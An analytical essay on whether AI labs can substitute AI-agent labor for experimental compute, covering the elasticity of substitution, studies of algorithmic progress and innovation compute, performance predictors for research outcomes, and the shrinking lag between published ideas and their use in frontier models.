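$$F = \frac{2}{1/E + 1/L}$$

If E falls from 1 to 0.1 while L rises from 0.01 to 1, research effort grows about ninefold, from 0.02 to 0.18. Effort rises despite the tenfold drop in experiments because labor was the scarcer input at the start. But with E at 0.1, effort cannot exceed 0.2, so even unlimited labor could add only another 10 percent. A decade of steady progress is therefore consistent with a low σ and a bottleneck that is about to appear.

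Davidson's argument also assumes that researchers kept discovering better algorithms at the same rate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain by removing improvements from a small model and measuring how much more compute it needed for the same result. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient. That figure includes the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. When they added other papers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain at small scale was still less than 100-fold.

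Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, from 7.9-fold for an easy target to 29-fold for a harder one. For an early version of the Transformer, they extrapolated a 352-fold advantage at 2023 training budgets. A second change, to the balance between model size and training data, also matters more at large scale and contributed a factor of 3.7. These two changes made up 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the total 3,360-fold gain they accounted for.

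The reason is a difference in slopes. Suppose a model's avoidable error falls with training compute C as aC^(−α) under the old algorithm and as bC^(−β) under the new one, with β larger than α. The factor by which the new algorithm reduces the compute needed to match the old one is then

$$f(C) = \text{constant} \times C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

which keeps growing with C. If α is 80 percent of β, a run with a million times as much compute gains 16 times as much from the new algorithm.

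A small test can therefore lead a lab to reject a good idea. For example, a new algorithm might need twice as much compute as the old one at the test's scale, so that f is 0.5. With the same slopes, it would match the old one's efficiency at 32 times that scale and be eight times as efficient at a million times that scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a shortage of compute can keep researchers from discovering such algorithms, as well as benefiting from them.

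Their results also mean that measured progress can continue without new discoveries. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as developers add compute, even if nobody improves the Transformer. In one of their projections, the efficiency of successive models rises by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays flat relative to ordinary Transformers. So the steady progress Davidson relies on might partly reflect larger training runs, and the rate of discovery could have slowed without anyone noticing.

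The historical cases are less discouraging for small experiments than this suggests. The Transformer was almost eight times as efficient as the LSTM at the smallest scale, so a small test would almost certainly have detected its advantage. Gundlach and colleagues used models with no more than 29 million parameters to show that this advantage grows with scale. In the example of the rejected algorithm, a second test at ten times the size would raise f from 0.5 to 0.79, and a careful researcher would conclude that the idea deserved a larger trial.

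The error about how to balance model size and training data is a better example of small runs misleading the field. Researchers at OpenAI recommended too little data in 2020, partly because their models were small, and others corrected the recommendation two years later with much larger runs. But later work found two other causes of the error, a mistake in counting parameters and an unsuitable learning-rate setting. More careful analysis might have caught both without large runs.

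The estimates themselves also warrant caution. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to budgets more than a million times as large as those at which their fitted curves begin, and their study covers no innovations after 2023. Progress at a fixed small scale has since been fast by at least one measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But training time also depends on how well the code uses the chips, which Gundlach and colleagues leave out. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have produced algorithms suited to large scale because labs were scaling up. If compute had been fixed, they might have looked for and found a different kind.

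### What past innovations cost to develop

Another approach to the dispute is to measure how much compute researchers used to develop the methods in leading models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for every model trained in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips. The Transformer, for example, took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips.

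About half of the innovations took no more compute than training GPT-2, and about half also needed no more hardware than eight H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023. Nine of the 36 used negligible compute, mostly because they performed the same calculation more efficiently. Researchers didn't have to train a model to show that such a method worked, though some briefly needed thousands of chips to test it. Barnett wanted to find out whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting access to compute, and he concluded that limits alone probably wouldn't slow it dramatically.

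In absolute terms, however, experiments have become much larger. Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, the compute behind an innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. In Barnett's catalog, 9 of the 14 innovations from 2023 and 2024 took more than 10²² operations, compared with 3 of the 22 earlier ones.

Experiments have become smaller relative to the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. If that estimate and Barnett's are both right, the compute behind a typical innovation shrank by almost 40 percent a year as a fraction of a large training run, or tenfold in about five years. The fraction would still have shrunk if the compute behind innovations grew by a factor of 3.38 a year, the top of Barnett's confidence interval. This supports Davidson's claim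 that researchers have made do with ever smaller fractions of frontier compute.

The main weakness of Barnett's method is that papers report only some of the experiments behind them. The final models, comparisons and safety tests in Kyutai's Moshi paper took about 15 percent of the project's compute, and the rest went to design work, debugging and failed runs. If that were typical, Barnett's figures would be about seven times too low. A constant factor wouldn't affect the trend, but the factor may well have changed. Barnett also points out that researchers could have managed with less compute if they had needed to, so his figures don't show the minimum that an innovation requires.

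Developers may also test a method further after the original paper. DeepSeek ran its own experiments before adopting fill-in-the-middle, a technique in which a model learns to supply missing text. Those experiments took 8.6 × 10²² operations, about a third more than the original research. A method can start out in small experiments and still need large ones before a developer will risk using it in a frontier run. Barnett counted such validation only where a paper reported it, and he had no access to the internal research of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

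### Adaptation or a shortage of compute

Even a well-measured shift to small runs could mean either that labor is replacing compute or that a lab is short of compute, and the records of its runs would look the same in both cases. Suppose a lab used to test changes to its training method at 10 percent of full size, and 95 percent of its choices turned out to be right. It now tests them at 1 percent. If agents have improved the design of the tests enough to keep 95 percent of the choices right, labor has replaced compute. But the lab may have merely diverted its chips to paying customers and now get only 80 percent right, in which case the shortage of compute has made its decisions worse.

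OpenAI went through something like the second case in August 2026. On August 7 it confined Astra, its newest class of model, to more secure research environments because of evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other classes rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra's share of the work fell from about 25 percent to 11 percent.

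Researchers had lost access to Astra, the model they wanted to use, and used the chips for experiments on other models instead. If those models were mostly smaller, an outsider tracking the size of experiments would have seen a rapid shift to small scale, even though labor had not become cheaper and researchers had not found a way to learn about Astra from other models.

Evidence of adaptation would have to include how good a lab's decisions are. The lab could record its prediction from each small run and compare it with the result at a larger size. It would also have to test at the larger size some of the ideas it had rejected after small runs, because otherwise it would never find the good ones it had missed. If the predictions stayed equally accurate while the runs shrank relative to the frontier, small experiments would be replacing large ones. The lab would still have to show that extra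 labor was responsible, since an improvement like the lower learning rate for proxy models has the same effect and requires hardly any labor.

Barnett expects that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for different kinds of innovation. Some of the methods they developed might be worth keeping once compute was plentiful again, so it would be informative to see what a lab does when a shortage ends. If it returns to large experiments, the small ones were probably a poor substitute. If it keeps running small experiments even though it has enough compute for large ones, and its choices still work at full scale, its methods have probably changed.

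## Does spending on tools and performance predictors reveal a shift?

Before a lab can safely give up large runs, it has to build a performance predictor to estimate their results, compare the forecasts with enough large runs to know how often they are wrong, and convince its researchers to rely on them. Spending on predictors and the software tools around them should therefore rise before large runs become rarer, which would make it an earlier sign of substitution than compute per researcher or experiment size.

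More spending wouldn't by itself show that σ was high or rising. A predictor that saves 10 percent of experimental compute is worth up to $10 million a year to a lab that spends $100 million a year on experiments, and up to $1 billion to a lab that spends $10 billion. A growing lab will therefore spend more on predictors even if σ and the cost of labor stay the same. Spending on predictors would be stronger evidence if it grew faster than spending on experiments just as agents were making labor cheaper.

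Checking a predictor also takes large runs, which count as experiments, so a lab that is preparing to replace compute with labor may at first seem to be doing the opposite.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

Until 2025, most predictors worked by measuring something cheap and extrapolating from it. Scaling-law extrapolation became standard for language models after 2020. Researchers train several small models, measure each one's loss (its average error in predicting text) and fit a curve. Magnusson and colleagues used

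$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E$$

where C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and A and α describe how quickly the rest shrinks. Developers care about tasks more than loss, so a second, S-shaped curve converts the predicted loss into accuracy on a benchmark:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

With curves fitted to all the smaller models, this method predicted the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models with an average error of 3.1 percentage points. A version that treated model size and the amount of data as separate variables was off by 65 points, probably because both had increased together and the fit couldn't separate their effects. Even a 3-point error may be too large for choosing between two recipes that differ by 1 point.

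Developers also need a way to transfer settings from small models to large ones, because the best learning rate for a small model is usually too high for a large one. Magnusson and colleagues took their learning rates from a published rule, which set them at 0.014 for the smallest model and 0.0021 for the largest. Under this rule, a model eight times as large gets about half the learning rate. Another technique, introduced in 2022, rescales a model's internal quantities with its width so that the best learning rate stays about the same at every size. Either approach lets a lab tune its settings on small models.

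Early stopping saves compute within a set of runs. Suppose a lab has 16 candidates. It trains each for one-sixteenth of a full run, drops the worse half, trains the remaining eight to one-eighth of a full run, and continues this way until one candidate completes its run. This takes as much compute as three full runs instead of 16, but it may eliminate a candidate that starts slowly and would have ended up the best. Magnusson and colleagues found that partly trained models were as good a guide to the best data as smaller, fully trained models that used the same compute.

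Rankings of data recipes based on small models improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of correct choices. Predicting results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, took five orders of magnitude less compute than predicting them on some other benchmarks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were barely better than chance unless they came from partly trained 1-billion-parameter models. A benchmark is easier to predict when the recipes' scores are far apart and repeated runs of the same recipe give similar scores.

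*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) reexamined models from earlier projects and found that, more often than not, performance on individual tasks followed no predictable scaling law. Performance sometimes got worse with scale, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably.

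The same paper reports that loss corresponds to a model's abilities more dependably when the training data stay the same, even if the model's size, design or settings change. Small runs judged by loss should therefore be more reliable for choosing a model's design than its data. Magnusson and colleagues could still choose data correctly 80 percent of the time because they compared benchmark scores directly and needed only to rank the recipes.

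Better methods might overcome some of these failures, as Lourie and colleagues acknowledge. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed formula with a neural network that learned from published models how performance tends to develop during training. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve.

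### Predicting which idea will win

Language models can also judge an idea before anyone has tested it at any scale. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, removed the results, and asked models which idea had won on most benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs and given a search tool for older papers, was right on 77 percent of 1,585 new pairs. Models without the fine-tuning did no better than guessing.

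On 45 pairs from language research, the system was right 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 48.9 percent for a majority vote of five experts. Using the best expert on each topic, chosen in hindsight, gave a human score of only 60 percent. The hardest test used 33 pairs with unpublished ideas, which the model could not have seen. It got 21 right, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. Still, each of those ideas had taken more than 100 hours to implement, so even slightly better guesses would be useful.

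Training on past results seems to matter more than general ability. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) fine-tuned a small open model to pick the more successful of two research ideas. It scored 77.1 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. The fine-tuned model was right on 71 percent of the closest pairs and 86 percent of pairs with a moderate gap. Outside language research, the fine-tuned models mostly scored between 41 and 49 percent, and GPT-5 scored 46. Random guessing would score only 25 percent, because a model had to give the same answer when the two ideas were presented in the opposite order.

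AI agents can write far more programs than they have the compute to run, so they must often choose which ones to run. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* that DeepSeek-V3.2 could pick the better of two such programs without running them 61.5 percent of the time, and GPT-5.1 could do so 58.8 percent of the time.

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) lets the predictor run small pilot experiments as well. On 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier agent runs, its accuracy rose steeply with the first few minutes of testing and slowly after that.

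| Basis for the choice | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One frontier model's judgment | 65–67% |
| Three models' judgments, weighed by an AI arbiter | 69% |
| Pilot experiments of up to 5 minutes | 79% |
| Pilot experiments of up to 30 minutes | 83% |
| Pilot experiments of up to 4 hours | 84% |

They then used the predictor in a research agent that had one chip for 24 hours on each of 20 tasks. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate programs instead of one, and ran in full only the one the predictor selected. It reached the ordinary agent's final score in about 15 hours, with or without pilot experiments. This directly substitutes labor for compute, since the agent did much more reasoning per experiment and needed almost 40 percent less time on the chip. But the advantage in any single comparison was modest. A random run with the predictor beat a random run without it about 59 percent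 of the time, and the lower end of the confidence interval was barely above 50 percent.

### Does the accuracy come from thinking or from experiments?

Recent evidence mostly suggests that performance predictors mainly need records of past experiments, so their quality depends on the compute already used for those experiments. If more thinking turns out to be enough to improve them, cheap agents will soon make large runs less necessary.

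In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of changes to small models and training programs. Across five research settings, showing it the results of earlier experiments in the same setting raised the average correlation between its ranking of the changes and the true ranking from 0.51 to 0.77. Results from other settings helped less. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding past results at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89. Producing all the experiment results took about 172,000 hours on H100 chips.

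Reasoning made more difference in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), where the models had no such records. Five models predicted the effects of 288 ideas for eight past data science competitions. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49 at the highest reasoning level (meaning that predictions and outcomes shared about half their variation) and 0.35 at the lowest. It correctly predicted whether an idea would help or hurt 82 percent of the time. This probably overstates its value to a lab, because Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to worsen the score, while real researchers choose among ideas that are all supposed to work.

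The most specialized predictor needed the most experiments. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on the code and output of almost 500,000 programs that agents had run. The model correctly predicted what a new program would print, including errors and scores, for 77.9 percent of programs, compared with 41.1 percent for a much larger model without this training. The paper's agent runs a program mainly when the predictor has low confidence or predicts a new best score. But the test programs were for the same 17 tasks as the training data, so a lab would have to collect new runs for a new kind of research.

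A record of past experiments can inform many later decisions, so it is more like equipment than supplies that research uses up. Labs with a long history of experiments may therefore be able to substitute labor for compute more easily than newer labs. Their advantage would shrink whenever research moved to methods the old records didn't cover.

### What an 80 percent predictor is worth

Suppose a small run takes 1 percent of the compute of a full run, and comparing two small runs identifies the better of two data recipes 80 percent of the time. Training both recipes at full size takes the compute of 2 full runs. Two small runs followed by one full run of the recipe that did better take 1.02, so the lab saves 0.98 of a full run.

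A lab using the predictor trains the worse recipe one time in five. If that recipe needs 10 percent more compute to give an equally good model, the errors add an average of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 units of compute, about a fiftieth of what the predictor saves. Testing both recipes at full size would save compute only if the worse one needed almost six times as much as the better one. Testing both also becomes worthwhile if a better model is worth much more than its training costs. If the better recipe would bring in $1 billion more in sales and a full run costs $100 million, the errors cost $200 million on average and the predictor saves only $98 million.

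With more recipes, the question is how good the chosen one will be. Bansal and colleagues show that if predictions and outcomes follow a normal distribution, the idea that a model ranks highest yields on average √R² of the best idea's gain, measured from the average idea. For Claude Opus 5.5, that is 70 percent. Under the same assumption, a predictor that is right about a fraction p of pairs captures a share of

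$$\sin\left(\pi\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

which is 81 percent when p is 0.8, but only 45 percent when p is 0.65. The table applies this to a choice among 16 recipes. Quality is in standard deviations above the average recipe.

| Method | Compute, in full runs | Average quality of the chosen recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one at random and train it | 1 | 0 |
| Test all 16 in small runs, train the winner | 1.16 | 1.43 |
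| Test all 16 in small runs, train the top three | 3.16 | about 1.7 |
| Train 8 at full size | 8 | 1.42 |
| Train all 16 at full size | 16 | 1.77 |

Testing all 16 recipes with small runs works as well as testing eight with full runs and takes about a seventh of the compute. Training the top three at full size recovers most of the loss that errors in the small runs would have caused. The lab could also use the saved compute to test more recipes. Small runs of 100 recipes would do about as well as full runs of almost 30, if somebody could come up with 100 worth testing. Cheap labor helps mainly by supplying recipes worth testing.

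Results from Foster and colleagues' agent provide a rough check on the formula. Given accuracies of 66 percent without pilot experiments and 79 percent with them, the formula predicts that the agent should capture about 48 and 79 percent of the possible gain. It captured 42 and 70 percent of the gain achieved by an agent that tried every candidate without the trials counting against its budget. The accuracies came from different tasks and stronger models, so some shortfall was to be expected.

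A frontier lab would probably gain less than the table suggests. Magnusson and colleagues' 25 recipes differed a lot, while a lab usually compares variations on a recipe that is already good. It is harder to predict which of two recipes is better when they are close. The formula also assumes that the best ideas are no harder to recognize than others, which is false for ideas whose advantage appears only at large scale.

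### Why outsiders can't see the spending

A lab's accounts don't separate spending on performance predictors from other research spending. They include the staff who build predictors under salaries and the runs that test them under compute. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing combines research compute with the compute for serving customers, so readers can't use it to work out the much smaller amount spent on predictors.

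Job titles are no more helpful, because a "research engineer" might build predictors, launch more experiments or do both. In their proposal for measuring automation, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies record how researchers spend their time. They expect this to be informative but to take somewhat more effort than counting staff. Such records could distinguish time spent predicting results from time spent running experiments, if companies defined the categories that way. Acquisitions of companies that make research tools are public, but a buyer may want the staff or the customers more than the tools, and acquisitions don't include the tools that labs build themselves.

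Publications are the most visible sign of this spending. *AI Research Preference Models* has 33 authors, almost all of them affiliated with Meta, and Amazon researchers led the work on past experimental records. These papers show that large companies are investing in prediction, but not how much. A lab with an unusually good predictor also has a strong reason to keep it secret.

Even with perfect accounts, spending on tools would be an ambiguous sign of a shift. Software that makes experiments easier to launch leads to more of them, while a performance predictor makes some unnecessary. The cost of building tools is also changing. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude to build exploratory tools that nobody would otherwise have built. If the cost of building a tool fell tenfold and a lab built five times as many, its spending on tools would halve.

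### Measuring the predictors instead

Outsiders could measure how good predictors are without knowing what anyone spent on them. Magnusson and colleagues measure decision accuracy, the share of pairs of recipes for which the predicted winner also wins at full size. The useful indicator would be the smallest share of a full run's compute that a method needs to reach a given accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues' simple ranking needed about 2 percent to reach 80 percent accuracy. If new methods needed only 0.2 percent on the same recipes, researchers would be getting the same information from a tenth of the compute.

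Researchers could test new prediction methods cheaply because the 1,050 models are public and don't need to be trained again. Training them took about 820,000 H100 hours, which would cost between $1.2 million and $2.5 million at the rental prices in Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5. But the largest model has only about a billion parameters. At the same ratio of data to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so repeating the exercise with models ten times as large would take about 100 times as much compute and cost well over $100 million. Public tests are therefore likely to stay far below the frontier, where the dispute about compute bottlenecks matters most.

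The test would also need fresh comparisons, because language models may have been trained on the results of public ones. Wen and colleagues used recent and unpublished ideas for this reason. Labs can also keep their best predictors private, so a public score would give only a lower bound on how well predictors can perform.

Anthropic has published one result of this kind from inside a lab. In its test on researchers' wrong turns, Claude Mythos Preview scored 64 percent in April 2026, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. The increase is more informative than the level because all the models were tested on the same moments. Similar scores for choosing experiments, together with the compute each choice required, would be more useful than a figure for tool spending.

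### Better prediction without a higher σ

A large improvement in prediction does not necessarily mean that σ has risen. In Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier model, a better predictor raises x, the gain from extrapolation, so the same chips provide more useful experiments. This is biased technical change, which leaves σ unchanged.

The improvement can still look like substitution. If σ is 0.5 and a new predictor makes experimental compute four times as productive, a cost-minimizing lab will use half as much compute per unit of labor at the same prices. If compute was two-thirds of its research budget, that share falls to half. An outside observer who knew that agents had also become cheaper might attribute the change to their lower price, although the predictor alone would have caused it.

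Whether labor keeps improving the predictor matters more for an intelligence explosion than the label does. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, which they say would be true if AI systems extrapolated no better than people. Wen and colleagues' comparison with experts is some evidence against this, although it covers only 45 pairs. The table below shows the pace of research when compute is fixed, σ is 0.5 and both inputs have equal weight. In the last column, x grows as labor to the power 0.3, an arbitrary exponent.

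| Labor | Predictor unchanged | Predictor improves fourfold once | Predictor improves with labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.8 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 100× | 2.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| 1,000× | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.8 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 8 | none |

A single improvement to the predictor raises the ceiling from 2 to 8 and then stops helping. If labor keeps improving the predictor, the ceiling disappears even though σ never changes. With 100 times today's labor, an observer would see the same pace in both cases.

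How a predictor works gives some indication of which case applies. Ko and colleagues' model needs one cheap query per program, so a lab would use it whatever labor cost, and improving it probably takes more recorded runs. Foster and colleagues' agent writes and compares 15 programs for every one it runs, which makes sense only when the agent's reasoning is cheap. If labs came to rely on predictors like the second, and used more reasoning per experiment each time agents became cheaper, that would be better evidence of substitution than any total for spending on tools.

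## Is the time from idea to use in frontier models getting shorter?

A lab that needs fewer large experiments should be able to put a good idea into its models sooner. Outsiders can estimate the time from idea to use, or adoption lag, from published papers and model reports. In public cases the lag seems to have fallen from years to months, but much of that drop would appear even if labs had not become faster.

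### What takes the time

An idea goes through five stages to reach users: someone thinks of it, gets a result in a small model, tests it at scale, includes it in a main training run, and releases the finished model. The first two stages are mostly thinking, coding and debugging. Testing at scale needs a lot of compute, although people or agents must also build the infrastructure and catch the bugs. The main run takes chips and calendar time, and release requires safety testing and business decisions.

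Suppose an idea takes 12 months to reach use in a frontier model: five of labor, four of tests at scale, and three for the main run and release. If agents do the labor five times as fast, the lag falls to eight months whether σ is low or high. If they also make half of the large tests unnecessary, it falls to about six. Only that further two-month drop would be evidence that labor is replacing compute, so the time spent on testing at scale is much more informative than the total lag.

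With a low σ, that stage could even get longer. If 20 ideas are waiting and a lab can run 10 large tests a month, a new idea waits about two months. If agents produce enough ideas that 60 are waiting, the wait is six months. The lab could shorten the queue by rejecting weak ideas without a large test, which would substitute labor for compute. Buying chips would also shorten the queue, but it isn't substitution.

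The stages that depend on human labor are getting shorter. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an AI agent that proposes programs, runs them and builds on the best ones. The agent sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. Optimizing such code used to take experts weeks, but with AlphaEvolve it took days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the agent found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

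None of this required labs to give up large tests. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve scored its changes to the Gemini code by how fast they ran. These changes, like 13 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalog, were only more efficient ways to do the same calculation, so validating them did not require a large training run. The time from idea to use could get much shorter for such innovations without being evidence about σ.

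The history of Muon shows the stages from idea to use more clearly than most. Muon is an optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. It came out of a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible. According to the blogger varunneal, the contest record has since dropped from 45 minutes to about 2.2. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compares it with other optimizers on a model with 124 million parameters. In February 2025, researchers at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, published a test at much larger scale. *MeqMuon* (2026) describes two modifications they had to add. One gradually shrinks the weights, and the other keeps each update close in size to those of AdamW, an older optimizer. Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2 followed in July.

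Testing at scale therefore took no more than about four months, and the main run and release took up to five. Kimi K2 also kept the update size that Moonshot had chosen for its smaller test model. DeepSeek's version, in a model released in 2026, differs only slightly. One company's large test may have let another company skip some of its own, which shortens the second company's testing without extra labor.

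### Dated cases

The table measures the lag from each idea's first public description to an early use in a large model. Barnett supplies most of the dates for ideas up to 2024. The later cases come mainly from two reports by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and from Kimi's announcement of Kimi K3. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) dates Kimi Delta Attention, and GMT8 Press' *Kimi's release of technical report receives praise from Musk* (2026) dates Attention Residuals. Where only the year is certain, the lag is a range or an upper limit.

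Several of the ideas concern attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate each word to earlier ones. Others concern mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word.

| Idea | Published | Used in | Lag in months | Lab's own idea? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization (chip programming) | Feb 2014 | DeepSeek-V3, Dec 2024 | 130 | No |
| RMSNorm (keeps signals at a stable size) | Oct 2019 | LLaMA, Feb 2023 | 40 | No |
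| SwiGLU (a network component) | Feb 2020 | LLaMA, Feb 2023 | 36 | No |
| Hash routing (mixture-of-experts) | 2021 | DeepSeek-V4, June 2026 | 54–65 | No |
| 8-bit number formats for training | June 2022 | DeepSeek-V3, Dec 2024 | 30 | No |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 | No |
| DeepSeekMoE (mixture-of-experts) | Jan 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 4 | Yes |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | Feb 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 3 | Yes |
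| Multi-token prediction | Apr 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, Dec 2024 | 8 | No |
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 0 | Yes |
| Load balancing without an extra loss (mixture-of-experts) | Aug 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, Dec 2024 | 4 | Yes |
| YOCO (reuses stored attention data) | 2024 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Sept 2026 | 21–32 | No |
| Muon (optimizer) | Late 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7–9 | No |
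| AlphaEvolve's faster training code | May 2025 | Gemini, before publication | Below 0 | Yes |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Oct 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 9 | Yes |
| Constrained hyper-connections (links between layers) | Start of 2026 | DeepSeek-V4, June 2026 | Under 6 | Yes |
| Attention Residuals (links between layers) | Mar 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4 | Yes |
| Engram (a memory module) | 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Sept 2026 | Under 9 | Yes |

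Ideas published before 2023 took at least 30 months to reach a frontier model, and most later ones took less than 10. But almost all the recent fast cases are ideas that a lab developed and used itself, while every idea from before 2023 came from outside the lab that used it. Among labs' own ideas, those published in 2024 took between zero and four months, and those from October 2025 onward took between four and about nine. AI agents were far weaker in 2024, so these cases are not evidence that agents have shortened the lag. Eight cases from two companies are also too few to show that the lag has grown.

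The recent cases also don't suggest that labs have stopped testing at scale. Moonshot tried Attention Residuals on a 48-billion-parameter model before releasing Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek found that the original hyper-connections often made training unstable when it stacked many layers, and it had to constrain them before using them in a large model. It carried multi-token prediction over to V4 unchanged because it had already validated the method in V3, whose main training run served as the large-scale test.

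Most of these models are also slightly behind the frontier. DeepSeek estimates in its report that V4 trails the best closed models by three to six months. The table uses open models because their developers explain how they built them.

### When does the clock start?

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several upcoming words at once. Barnett dates it to April 2024, but DeepSeek's V4 report also cites a version from 2020. Measuring from the 2020 version would lengthen the lag from eight months to more than four years. The same report credits GRPO to a 2025 paper, although DeepSeek researchers had described it in February 2024. An analyst who relied on that citation would date the method later than its use in DeepSeek-V2.

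Publication can also come long after a lab starts using an idea. AlphaEvolve's method of scheduling work in Google's data centers had been in production for over a year when Google DeepMind announced it. DeepSeek first described multi-head latent attention in the report on the model that used it, so the lag of zero leaves out development time. Llama 2's lag was only two months, but a model of its size takes months to train, so Meta had probably chosen grouped-query attention, or something like it, before Google's paper came out.

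If labs become more secretive, measured lags could fall while real ones stay the same. A lab that used to publish an idea after its first successful experiment might now wait until it is about to release a model that uses the idea. Ideas it never publishes don't enter the data.

Other ideas have to wait for hardware. DeepSeek-V4 stores part of the model in a 4-bit number format, but according to its report, current chips perform the relevant calculations no faster than with 8-bit numbers. Future chips could do them a third more efficiently. An idea that waits four years for a suitable chip will have a long lag even if researchers could have tested it in a week. Warp specialization is an extreme case, since it appeared three years before the Transformer. Scale can cause a similar delay. Whitfill and Wu note that algorithms suited to GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4. An algorithm could also be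 bad for GPT-2 but suit GPT-4, so a lab may reasonably ignore an idea until its models are large enough to benefit.

The measured lag also depends on which model is chosen. Google's PaLM used SwiGLU ten months before LLaMA did, so measuring to PaLM would shorten that lag from 36 months to 26. DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a 2025 method, was already in DeepSeek's own models when Moonshot adopted it in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was released in November 2026 according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Measuring to a second lab's use, rather than the first use, includes the time an idea takes to spread as well as the speed of the fastest lab.

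### Release schedules

An idea that is ready the day after a main training run starts usually has to wait for the next one. If a lab starts a run every 18 months and ideas become ready at random times, the average wait is nine months. With a run every three months, the wait is six weeks. More frequent runs could therefore shorten the average lag by more than seven months without any change in how researchers test ideas.

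The gap between DeepSeek's reports shrank by about this much, from eighteen months between V3 and V4 to three between V4 and V4.1-Flash. Engram's short lag may be due as much to that timing as to fast development. After the main training run for V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek also trained a part that drafts several words ahead to speed up the model's output. Additions like this don't have to wait for a new run.

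Google DeepMind released four Gemini 4 variants between October 13 and November 18, 2026. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the faster launches and quality gains. *Google lo admite* (Qué!, 2026) also points to Google's own chips and heavy investment. The four variants may share many of the same new ideas, in which case releasing them close together doesn't mean that each idea went into use faster.

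Safety measures can lengthen the time from idea to use. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. The pause delayed any new training method waiting for those runs, even if the evidence for it was strong.

### Why the newest ideas always look fast

Attention Residuals appeared in March 2026, so its lag could be at most nine months as of that December. Other ideas from that month may take five years to reach a large model, as hash routing did, but they aren't in the table because nobody has used them yet.

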